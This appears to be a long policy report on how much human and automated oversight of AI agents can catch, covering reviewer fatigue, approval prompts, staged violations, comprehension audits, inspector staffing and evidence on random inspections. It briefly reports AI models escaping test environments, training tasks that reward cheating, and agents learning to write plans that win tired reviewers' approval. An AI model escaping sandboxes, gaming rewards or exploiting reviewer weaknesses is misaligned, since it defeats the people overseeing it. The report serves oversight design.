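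The 63% is less reassuring than it sounds, because more than half of it comes from agents that never do anything harmful. At that value of p, 58% of the agents that do cause harm cause it only once. Anthropic's better argument is that p is unlikely to be exactly at its worst value. If agents committed five harmful acts on average, only about 3% of those that did any harm would stop at one. But a monitor that can't recognize a kind of violation will miss it however often it happens.

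### What screening does to reviewers

The 70% for reviewers in that calculation comes from *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), an experiment in which people looked for tools on a cluttered screen, roughly as an airport screener looks for knives. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no." Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

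In the base-rate example, slightly fewer than one in a hundred alerts are real. If reviewers of AI sessions behaved like the people in the experiment, they would dismiss about three of the nine real alerts each day. A reviewer with five minutes to read a transcript may be more careful than someone glancing at a picture, but there is also more to overlook in a long transcript.

People also tend to miss more the longer they watch. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each half hour after that. Later researchers called this drop in detection the vigilance decrement.

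Reviewers at AI companies have also dismissed correct alerts. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, and automated monitors flag tasks that reward cheating or don't work properly. The company found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026 it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge every flagged one. It froze changes for about a month to catch up, and in that time flagged more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

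*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this kind of overload among the ways that multi-agent systems can fail. Such overload is a reason to doubt that software frees oversight from staff limits. If traffic doubles while the monitor and the base rate stay the same, the alerts double too. The company then has to hire more reviewers, give each alert less time, or raise the threshold for an alert.

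### When people approve an agent's every step

Many deployers involve people earlier, by making an agent ask permission before it takes a risky step. The person who approves the step is often the person who wants the work finished. Anthropic reported in February that its own employees' approvals were weak protection. Claude Code asks before running a command that the user has not already allowed, but a harmful command could probably get through if it looked relevant to the task. Almost none of the commands are malicious, so users have little reason to be careful. Most users also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

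*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's judgment over one's own. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that announced events as they happened, and these students missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. An engineer who knows that a monitor also checks the agent's work may likewise stop looking for problems the monitor misses.

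In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. But they also took shortcuts because agent-written code is hard to review. Some treated code as correct once it had passed its tests, although tests can miss faults. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers. All of them used agents regularly, and less experienced people probably do worse at overseeing them.

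The decline may get worse the longer people oversee agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on automation and argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the skills it requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A developer who spends a year only approving code gets less practice at writing it, and so at spotting its errors.

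If attention runs down with use, asking a person about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model to test this. He wrote down 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. He labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of judging the nth action correctly was

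reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action until reliability falls to 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th action.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
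| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions lets through some dangerous ones that the software scored too low, but sending more actions tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones along with the rest. The safest share of actions to send is somewhere in between.

No real person took part in this, and Turan makes clear that the result follows from the assumed formula. The model is also a limited guide to actual workplaces because two-thirds of its actions were dangerous, whereas almost none are in real traffic, and its reviewer never rests. Under the same formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without a mistake. The model therefore supports adding reviewers or breaks as much as it supports reducing alerts. A firm that can't afford more reviewers or breaks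 should be selective about which actions it sends for review.

Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. If human reviewers differ as much, whether an alert counts as false will depend partly on who reviews it.

### Ways to keep reviewers alert

One of the cheapest remedies is to hide fake violations among the alerts. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners see. Suppose the provider in the example adds 100 staged cases a day to its 1,009 alerts. About 10% of the alerts then show a violation, real or staged, up from 0.9%. If reviewers respond like the people in Wolfe's experiment, their miss rate falls from about 30% to 16%, and they catch between seven and eight of the nine real cases a day instead of about six. The provider needs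 one more reviewer to handle the extra alerts. But the staged cases have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot them and keep missing real violations.

Staged cases also measure how good the reviewers are, much as the back-checks in Gujarat measured the auditors. If reviewers miss 30 of 100 staged cases, their true miss rate is probably between 21% and 39%. After a month, the provider would know the rate to within a couple of percentage points. The five transcripts in Anthropic's test provide much less evidence, and they tested the second filter, not the people who read what it passes on.

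Feedback seems to help too. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept performance up when targets became rare again. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could take back their last answer. Many of the misses had apparently been hasty key presses. A review tool could have a button that reopens the previous case.

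Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice when they are tired, and adding steps that make them stop and think. Mackworth's results suggest short turns, perhaps half an hour of alerts followed by other work. One added step could be to hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, because people tend to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it first. If this raised the time per alert from five minutes to seven, the provider would need about 15 reviewers a day instead of 11.

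Software can also block an action before a person reviews it. After its models reached real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A slow or tired reviewer then matters less because the software has already stopped the harm. But false alarms now interrupt people's work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the provider in the example would cut off 1,000 harmless sessions a day. Automatic blocking therefore suits a few clearly dangerous actions better than a broad search for anything suspicious.

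None of these remedies gives a company a reason to look hard for its own violations. Public inspectors or outside auditors could give it one by testing its monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators check how much traffic a company's monitors cover, how accurate they are, and whether alerts lead to a proper review. An inspectorate could also insert staged violations into a provider's traffic and count how many the provider reported. If it used 100 cases a year for each of 20 providers, it would run 2,000 tests a year, and it could reuse many of the cases.

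Automated monitoring with human review could be an efficient use of staff for a small inspectorate, because one provider's monitor may cover thousands of deployments. It would not cover deployers that run a downloaded model on their own servers, where no provider sees the logs. Those deployers would have to run the monitor and read the alerts themselves, and a firm with ten employees is unlikely to have anyone to spare for that.

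## The case for limiting deployment to what people can check

A firm with nobody to spare for reading alerts could run fewer AI agents or give them less to do. Supporters of limits want this to be the rule wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. They argue that if AI systems produce more than people can check, either the checking must grow or deployment must slow down.

### A queue that never clears

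Suppose AI agents at a software company submit 400 code changes a day, and ten reviewers can each examine 20 a day. The backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 4,000 after 20 working days. Clearing it would take the whole team another 20 days, so each day of operation adds a day to the wait.

The company could hire ten more reviewers or halve the number of changes. If it does neither, it will probably cut each review from 24 minutes to 12, or release some changes unreviewed. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious flaw, a full review catches 80% of flaws, and a half-length review catches 50%:

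| Policy | Sound changes released a day | Flawed changes released a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review 200 fully and hold back the rest | 196 | 0.8 |
| Review all 400 in half the time | 392 | 4 |
| Review 200 fully and release the rest unreviewed | 392 | 4.8 |

If the company holds changes back instead of hurrying its reviews, it deploys 196 fewer sound changes a day and 3.2 fewer flawed ones. That is worthwhile only if a flawed change does more harm than about 61 sound ones do good. A flawed change may well do that much harm in software for insulin pumps, but probably not on a restaurant's website.

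Some evidence suggests that hurried reviews are worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Comprehension audits

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the figure, object that a person can approve work without understanding it. Their comprehension audits, in which staff explain a piece of work without AI's help, would make understanding a condition for continuing. An audit works like this:

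1. Auditors based inside the company choose a piece of work that somebody answers for, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. They choose by importance, novelty or signs of weak human review, and pick some at random.
2. They study the work without telling the team. They can drop a piece they chose themselves if the records show that staff understood it, but they have to go ahead with any that came up at random.
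3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. It lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defense. The team may use AI to find files but not to answer questions.
4. They grade what the team understood when it approved the work.

For each important question about design, code and process, at least one person on the team must have a good answer. The team only needs to be familiar with the results and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't do that yet.

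| Outcome | Typical reason | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Only minor gaps | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a departed colleague | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | One critical gap, or many gaps in an important part | The work stops, as does any release that depends on it, until auditors verify the remedy |
| Repeated failures | A pattern within one department | The department loses its permission to release, withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards |

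A team that fails can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The company is not allowed to discipline individuals over the result, so they have less reason to cheat.

The audits may not persuade a team to slow down by themselves. Suppose a lab completes 1,000 pieces of work a quarter and auditors examine two a week. Each piece has a 2.6% chance of an audit. If failing would delay the team's release by 30 days, the expected delay is less than one day. By Becker's condition, a team that needs a week to understand what its agents built would rather risk an audit. It would spend that week only if it thought the chance of an audit was at least about 23%. Targeting work that shows signs of weak review would raise the chance where it matters most, and the penalties for a whole department would add to the deterrent.

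Bodkin and colleagues mainly want the audits to reveal a general loss of understanding across a lab, and a small number of audits is enough for that. They propose a three-month trial in which two full-time auditors carry out 22 audits. If a tenth of all work would fail an audit, the trial would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. The trial wouldn't stop any work. If every team passed, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy.

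### Signs of thinner review

Bodkin and colleagues also measured human review in 2,135 open-source code repositories, most of them run by prominent AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code by the end. People still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for those changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

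Multiplying the two trends suggests that comments per contributor stayed level or rose by up to 30%. Reviewers may therefore be spreading the same amount of attention over nearly three times as much code. It is also possible that the code needs fewer comments because it is cleaner or more repetitive, or that an AI reviewer caught the obvious problems first.

The shift was larger for 42 accounts that use automated tools to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of these changes. By 2026 the share had dropped below 30%, though it was about 40% among repositories that were active throughout.

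### Redesigning work around the reviewer

Slowing the agents down does little good if reviewers still approve whatever they see. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to design both agents and overseers' jobs around human attention. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so reviewers see how the changes fit together. Software could check whatever needs no judgment. Before a risky step, the agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

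The deployer would also have to stop rewarding reviewers for how much they review and stop letting people approve work they benefit from. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying job without AI to keep up their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues would also watch for signs that review has become a formality, such as reviewers spending no longer on complicated work than on simple work. When reviewers miss planted errors, the deployer could give them a break, different work or more training. A stricter deployer could also cut the number of agents until the reviewers recover, so that the limit depends on how well people are checking. But measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers judge staff by review time, some will leave files open for longer.

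Poor reviews can also make later ones harder. If a developer uses people's approvals of an agent's plans to train it, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write plans that read smoothly. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using an agent differs from using a search engine because someone has to authorize the agent's actions while a long plan is under way, rather than judge a page of results. They are responding to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines.

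### Putting a price on reviewers' time

Naito would limit the work that reaches reviewers without anyone judging its quality first. He has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

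His scheme gives each submission a score based on features that a computer can count, each divided by its median in past submissions. In the simplest version,

score = max(1, x₁) × max(1, x₂) × ...

For code, x₁ could be the number of lines and x₂ the number of files. A change with three times the median lines and four times the median files scores 12. Each feature counts as at least 1, so a submitter can't offset a huge text by making another feature very small.

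The institution also fixes the total hours reviewers work in each period, so difficult submissions reduce the number of reviews completed but not the time each one gets. Anyone who exceeds the score threshold or a personal allowance must prove their identity and then spend their own time waiting to make each extra submission. Naito prefers waiting to fees because a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many people.

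Charging for this kind of burden changes behavior. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept equally broad protection. They may have packed more into each claim. An AI agent could do the same with code, or split one large change into twenty small ones. In Naito's simulations, his scheme keeps the load within capacity for a median of three years longer than better-resourced review alone. The advantage disappears in most runs if submitters find ways around the score within about six years. Naito assumed the ranges used in the simulations rather than measuring them.

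A company would find a limit easier to apply than a patent office would, because its managers control both the number of agents and the number of reviewers. An inspectorate that had to approve AI deployments would be closer to Naito's case, since it couldn't control how many firms applied.

### More inspectors, paid for by the industry

The number of people who check can also grow. Pour Demain's target of 160 supervisors by 2030, reported by Lawfare, is more than twice the EU AI Office's current enforcement staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

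Hiring them would be difficult. In autumn 2025, Transformer reported that the Office was advertising salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while leading AI companies often pay technical staff more than $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates found other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the Office was under pressure to balance nationalities. At least two of its staff moved to the UK's AI Security Institute that year, which can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. The institute had about 250 staff by August 2025.

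More staff also buy less time than one might expect. Naito shows that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year, multiplying the staff by m delays the point at which the work exceeds capacity by at least

ln(m) ÷ ln(1 + g) years

where g is the yearly growth of the work. Going from 71 people to 160 multiplies the staff by 2.25. If the work grew by 30% a year, that would gain the AI Office about three years, and if it doubled every year, little more than one. The Office would keep up for good only if its capacity grew as fast as the work, for instance because software let each inspector examine 30% more systems every year.

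Money should be the easier problem. 89 more people would cost about €13 million a year, assuming €150,000 each including overheads. American regulators already charge the industries they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget from fees, mostly from the companies it licenses. Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and in return the agency aims to meet deadlines for its reviews. The fee for a typical new drug application is now over $4 million.

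Such fees avoid the worst fault of the old audit system in Gujarat, because a company can't switch to a more lenient inspector. But a regulator may still grow reluctant to offend the companies that fund it, and deadlines can make reviewers rush. The AI Office would also need permission to spend the money on higher salaries, since a larger budget alone would not fill its vacancies.

### Mines, reactors and driverless taxis

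Governments set a minimum amount of checking in advance for some industries. American law requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration to inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Roughly 12,000 mines needed these inspections at the start of a recent audit, and the agency has about 1,200 enforcement staff. That is about ten mines per enforcement employee, compared with 7,300 workplaces per workplace safety inspector.

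The agency is meeting the requirement for underground coal mines in 2026. Appalachian Citizens' Law Center's *Filling the Gaps* (2026) found that inspectors completed inspections at all 89 active underground coal mines in the first quarter. They spent an average of 310 hours at each mine and issued 2,895 violations in total.

The evidence for other mines is weaker. The AFL-CIO said in April that the agency doesn't have enough inspectors to meet its legal duty, according to Common Dreams' *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (2026). Both findings could be true, since the agency's head told Congress that inspectors were traveling and working overtime to finish the mandatory visits. Total inspections fell 5%, according to a letter from the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026). In its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the Mine Safety and Health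 Administration promises to complete every mandatory inspection with 46 fewer enforcement staff. That promise may be harder for outsiders to check because the agency has stopped publishing some inspection data, according to Northey's *Miner's death prompts lawmaker questions about agency cuts* (2026).

The agency has overstated its record before. It reported completing nearly 100% of its mandatory inspections in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that the agency had missed 1,589 inspections between 2018 and 2021, equal to about 2% of those it recorded. In 982 of these cases, an inspector had found the mine idle and the agency had dropped the requirement. The missed inspections were concentrated in certain mines. According to Mining Connection, the inspector general found that 176 mines had gone at least two years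 in a row without an inspection.

A quota also doesn't guarantee that inspectors check everything important. In the quarter when they visited all 89 coal mines, they sampled silica dust, a cause of black lung disease, at only 81. They had last sampled one of the other eight in January 2022. Fixed visits can also crowd out targeted ones. The AFL-CIO says the agency has stopped its special inspections of mines with poor records, while the agency says it is concentrating its limited resources on duties set by law.

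Nuclear power plants get more intensive oversight. Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has based resident inspectors at the plants, usually two per site, who see ordinary working days as well as days when the plant has prepared for a visit.

Both arrangements put the duty on the inspectorate, so a mine can keep operating if an inspector fails to come. A ratio can instead put the duty on the company. Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in 2023 call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis, so a company that wants three more taxis must add another operator.

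How many machines one person can oversee depends on how often the machines need help. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars got help 2% to 4% of the time. If each car needed help 3% of the time, an assistant with 20 cars would face two or more requests at once about 12% of the time. If ten assistants shared 200 cars, more than ten cars would need help at once only about 4% of the time. A limit on AI agents per reviewer could likewise be higher for a large team than for one person working alone.

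Inspections at fixed intervals would suit a short list of large AI providers better than ordinary deployments. If the AI Office could make 710 examinations a year, it could inspect only 177 systems four times a year. But placing two resident inspectors at each of 20 providers would take 40 people, about as many as now work in the Office's safety unit.

### Delays, rivals and empty signatures

Limits harm people who would have benefited from faster deployment. A hospital that waits a year for approval of a tumor-detection tool may miss tumors the tool would have found. Naito replies that a right to apply doesn't include a right to an immediate decision, and that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, through long waits or careless reviews. This is a good answer when queues eventually clear. But if twice as much work keeps arriving as people can review, the limit permanently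 blocks half of it.

Supporters therefore narrow where the limits apply. Naito would apply his only in fields where errors can do severe harm and no mechanical check can show whether the work is correct. Bodkin and colleagues want to start with the labs that build the most advanced models.

A limit may also lead reviewers to sign off on work they don't understand, especially if their bonuses depend on releases. Comprehension audits address this problem, but auditors could become lenient if they depend on the lab for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues consider a mandatory audit one strong safeguard if the lab can't choose the auditor, and the results from Gujarat support this view. Their proposal also addresses the worry that staff will take the blame for systems nobody could control. The whole team would share responsibility for understanding the work, and a failure would lead to repairs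 instead of punishment.

Companies that wait to deploy AI may lose customers to rivals that don't. Comprehension audits take a lab only about seven staff hours each, so a rival gains much from skipping them only if it would fail them. Bodkin and colleagues still see a risk that competitive pressure will lead labs to weaken the audits, and they think outside rules binding all the competing labs would be the best protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require it. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, and one country's law wouldn't bind a competitor abroad.

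### Whether AI reviewers could replace the limit

AI may become better than people at reviewing changes. If an AI reviewer caught 90% of flaws in the opening example, the company could release all 392 sound changes a day along with only 0.8 flawed ones. That would be as safe as limiting releases to what people can check, with twice the output. Insisting on human review would then delay useful work without making releases safer.

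Naito replies that somebody has to verify the verifier, since the person who signs remains accountable. Bodkin and colleagues don't accept AI review as a substitute until someone has shown it is adequate. They add that people also need to understand the code that controls AI agents. Some researchers already aim to automate AI research without human inspection, but acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

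A company can test part of the claim by planting known flaws among the changes. With 200 planted flaws, it could measure a 90% catch rate to within about four percentage points. But the test covers only the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant, and a reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may miss the same flaws the agent does. The company could let AI review replace human review for kinds of change where it can plant realistic flaws, such as routine bug fixes, and limit the rest to what people can check.

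## Whether a small chance of inspection changes conduct

Each of the five views depends on firms behaving well when nobody is checking. A company that limits its AI agents to what its reviewers can check has to respect the limit on the many days when no inspector comes. An auditor who expects a repeat check on one audit in a hundred has to do the other 99 properly too. Researchers have tested whether occasional checks lead to this kind of conduct, mostly by studying factories, paper mills and taxpayers.

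### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that had not been chosen. Each chosen workplace was paired with the one closest to it in number of employees among those in the same industry and region.

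The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The true reduction is probably between 2% and 18% for injuries, and between 8% and 51% for costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because firms' own injury logs can mislead. Inspectors often tell a firm to keep better records, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. Levine testified to Congress (2012) that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor recordkeeping.

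Levine also told Congress that the team had analyzed the inspections as scientists analyze a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's review of the study rated its causal evidence only "moderate." The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, some of which the agency may have picked but never inspected. The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends beforehand. The researchers later had the full lists for OSHA's federal lottery and estimated effects of 4% to 9%, so the California result probably isn't due to the choice of comparison firms.

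Inspections did no detectable harm to the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment, payroll and sales were about the same in both groups, but the study could have missed a fall in sales of up to 8%. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, finds that high OSHA fines reduce employment and make a plant more likely to close, while low fines do the opposite.

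Some of the 9.4% fall in injuries may have nothing to do with fear of penalties, since an inspector may point out a hazard that the owner didn't know about and is glad to fix. At federal OSHA's pace, the effect on inspected firms alone can lower total injuries only slightly. If inspectors reach one workplace in 191 each year and the effect lasts five years, about 2.6% of workplaces benefit at any time. A 9.4% fall at those workplaces lowers total injuries by about a quarter of one percent. Even if inspectors went only to sites with five times the average number of injuries, the total would fall by little more than 1%. The other 97% of workplaces matter far more, and Levine said that his method did not measure how the threat of inspection affects them.

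### Sister sites and neighbors

OSHA's lottery gave researchers a way to look for effects on other workplaces. If chance decides which site gets an inspection, it also decides which sites have an inspected neighbor. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, a report for the Labor Department, compared serious injuries at sites connected to the lottery's winners and losers. The changes below are for each inspection in the previous four years:

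| Connection to the inspected site | Change in the rate of serious injuries | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same company, anywhere in the country | −2.2% | Yes |
| Same company, same OSHA region | −7.7% | Yes |
| Same company, same OSHA area office | −12.5% | No |
| Any company, same local labor market and broad sector | about −4% | No |
| Any company, same zip code and broad sector | about −5% | No |

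The 2.2% reduction in the first row amounts to 0.05 fewer serious injuries a year for every 100 workers. For a company with 2,000 workers at its other sites, that is one fewer a year, compared with an estimated reduction of about half an injury a year at the inspected site itself, based on the same lottery.

Companies had good reasons to spread the lesson to their other sites. After a serious violation at one site, an OSHA program moved the company's other sites up the inspection queue, so their chance of a visit was higher than the usual tiny one. OSHA could also treat a violation as a repeat offence if it had cited another of the company's sites under the same rule within the previous three years.

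For other companies, the report found no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues conclude that any such effect is probably much smaller than the one within companies, but their figures are too imprecise to confirm this. The margin of error in the fourth row runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 3%. They also could not measure the effect of the general threat of inspection, because sites not selected in the lottery faced that threat too.

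### Press releases about fines

Few people hear about a routine inspection at somebody else's factory. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a workplace's penalties reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade magazines. OSHA didn't publicize the cutoff, and workplaces just above it had much the same records as those just below. Whether a workplace near the cutoff got bad publicity was therefore close to chance.

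Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming* and its online appendix, used the penalty cutoff for press releases to measure how publicity about one workplace changed others. For three years after a penalty just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. But offices applied the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations per visit, which is a 73% drop from the 2.3 that inspectors usually found.

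Violations fell by about 30% within 50 km of the publicized workplace. The drop had not faded by the third year, and it covered rules that workplace hadn't broken as well as those it had. Serious accidents also became rarer, which matters because Johnson could observe violations only where inspectors went, and a press release might have changed where they went.

For comparison, an ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). On these figures, managers improved more after reading about a neighbor's fine than they would have after being inspected themselves. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release, because a release reaches so many workplaces.

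That number is only a rough guide. Johnson's 2017 draft put it at 40 or more inspections, on what it called a conservative reading. The 73% also has a wide margin of error, from about a fifth of violations to nearly all of them. Even if the true figure is 40, a press release is still worth many inspections.

The effect seems to depend on whether workers can act on the news. A press release cut violations at neighboring workplaces by about three-quarters where unions were strong. Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak, although that estimate is imprecise. He thinks employers feared that their own workers would use the publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If he is right, much of the deterrence came from the prospect of exposure, and inspections mattered because they produced findings to publicize.

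An agency can also lose this tool suddenly. Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that OSHA had published no press releases since 16 January 2025. OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) shows that it was naming employers again by February 2026. On Johnson's estimate, each release that OSHA didn't write in the meantime reduced compliance as much as 210 missing inspections would have.

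### Fines at American paper mills

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills violated their water pollution limits 423 times, and regulators issued 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state where it was issued.

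After one mill was fined, other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. The general effect on all mills in the state was a 64% fall in violations, and any extra effect on the fined mill raised the figure only to 67%. In the second year the general effect shrank to 27%. Shimshack and Ward interpret this as an effect of the regulator's reputation. Mills don't know how tough their regulator is, so they watch what it does and give more weight to recent events.

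Regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine, and these had no detectable effect on anyone. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than a fine did, and the effect had mostly disappeared after a year.

This result warrants some caution because there were only 24 fines and the mills already complied about 98% of the time. The two-thirds fall in violations reduced the share of mills violating their limits in a typical month from about 2% to less than 1%.

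Unlike most firms, the mills also had to report their discharges every month, and inspectors came about once a year. The regulator therefore knew about most violations, and the uncertainty was over whether it would act. It issued about one fine for every 18 violations. The study is good evidence that a small chance of a penalty can keep firms compliant when they believe the regulator is watching, but it doesn't show that a small chance of being watched would do the same.

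### What taxpayers do when nobody else reports

A Danish tax experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

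Employers, banks and others report 95% of Danish income directly to the authority. The audits found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of this income, compared with 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. These figures, from an earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, imply that about 2% of all income went untaxed. Nearly nine-tenths of the evasion was in the 5% of income that nobody else reported.

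A computer can compare the wage a Dane declares with the employer's figure, so a lie about wages is almost certain to be caught without an auditor's visit. Where only an audit would have exposed a lie, more than a third of the income went undeclared. Temperament is unlikely to explain why Danes were honest about their wages but not about their side jobs.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found in the working paper that Danes who got a letter threatening an audit declared more of the income that only they reported, and that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. An audit in the first year also led people to declare more in the second. But the letters said that either half or all of the recipients would be audited. The experiment did not test a letter stating a chance of 1 in 191, which probably would not have worried people much.

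### When an audit makes things worse

An audit can also reduce compliance. In 2012 Norman Gemmell and Marisa Ratto studied random audits by Britain's tax authority and found that people whose returns passed tended to declare less afterward. In 2020 Beer, Kasper, Kirchler and Erard reported a similar pattern among about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those who owed more tax after an audit reported 64% more income the following year than they otherwise would have, while those who owed no additional tax reported 15% less.

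People in the second group may have decided that another audit was unlikely so soon. Some had probably hidden income and learned that the auditor couldn't find it. If the two groups had similar incomes, these figures mean that audits raise reported income overall only when at least one in five finds something.

This is a problem for an inspectorate that is unlikely to detect violations. New York City's reviews of hiring audits, for instance, missed nearly all the potential violations that state auditors found in the same material. If employers respond as these taxpayers did, reviews of that quality might do more harm than no reviews at all, because firms with violations would learn that they are unlikely to be caught.

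### Escalating penalties, and certainty against severity

Harrington's scheme, in which one violation leads to closer watching and higher fines, has some support from real factories. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat air polluters in roughly this way, fining them heavily and sometimes designating them "high priority violators." In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) fitted a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under these rules to data on actual plants. They calculated that without escalation, pollution would do 164% more damage if fines stayed the same. Keeping the damage where it was would require raising fines by 519%, to about six times their level.

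Plants seem to want to avoid the designation as well as the fines, since it was a burden to most of them. These results come from a model, however, and no regulator has tested them by suspending escalation. The scheme also depends on repeat inspections, because a deployer that expects only one has no reason to care what would happen at a second.

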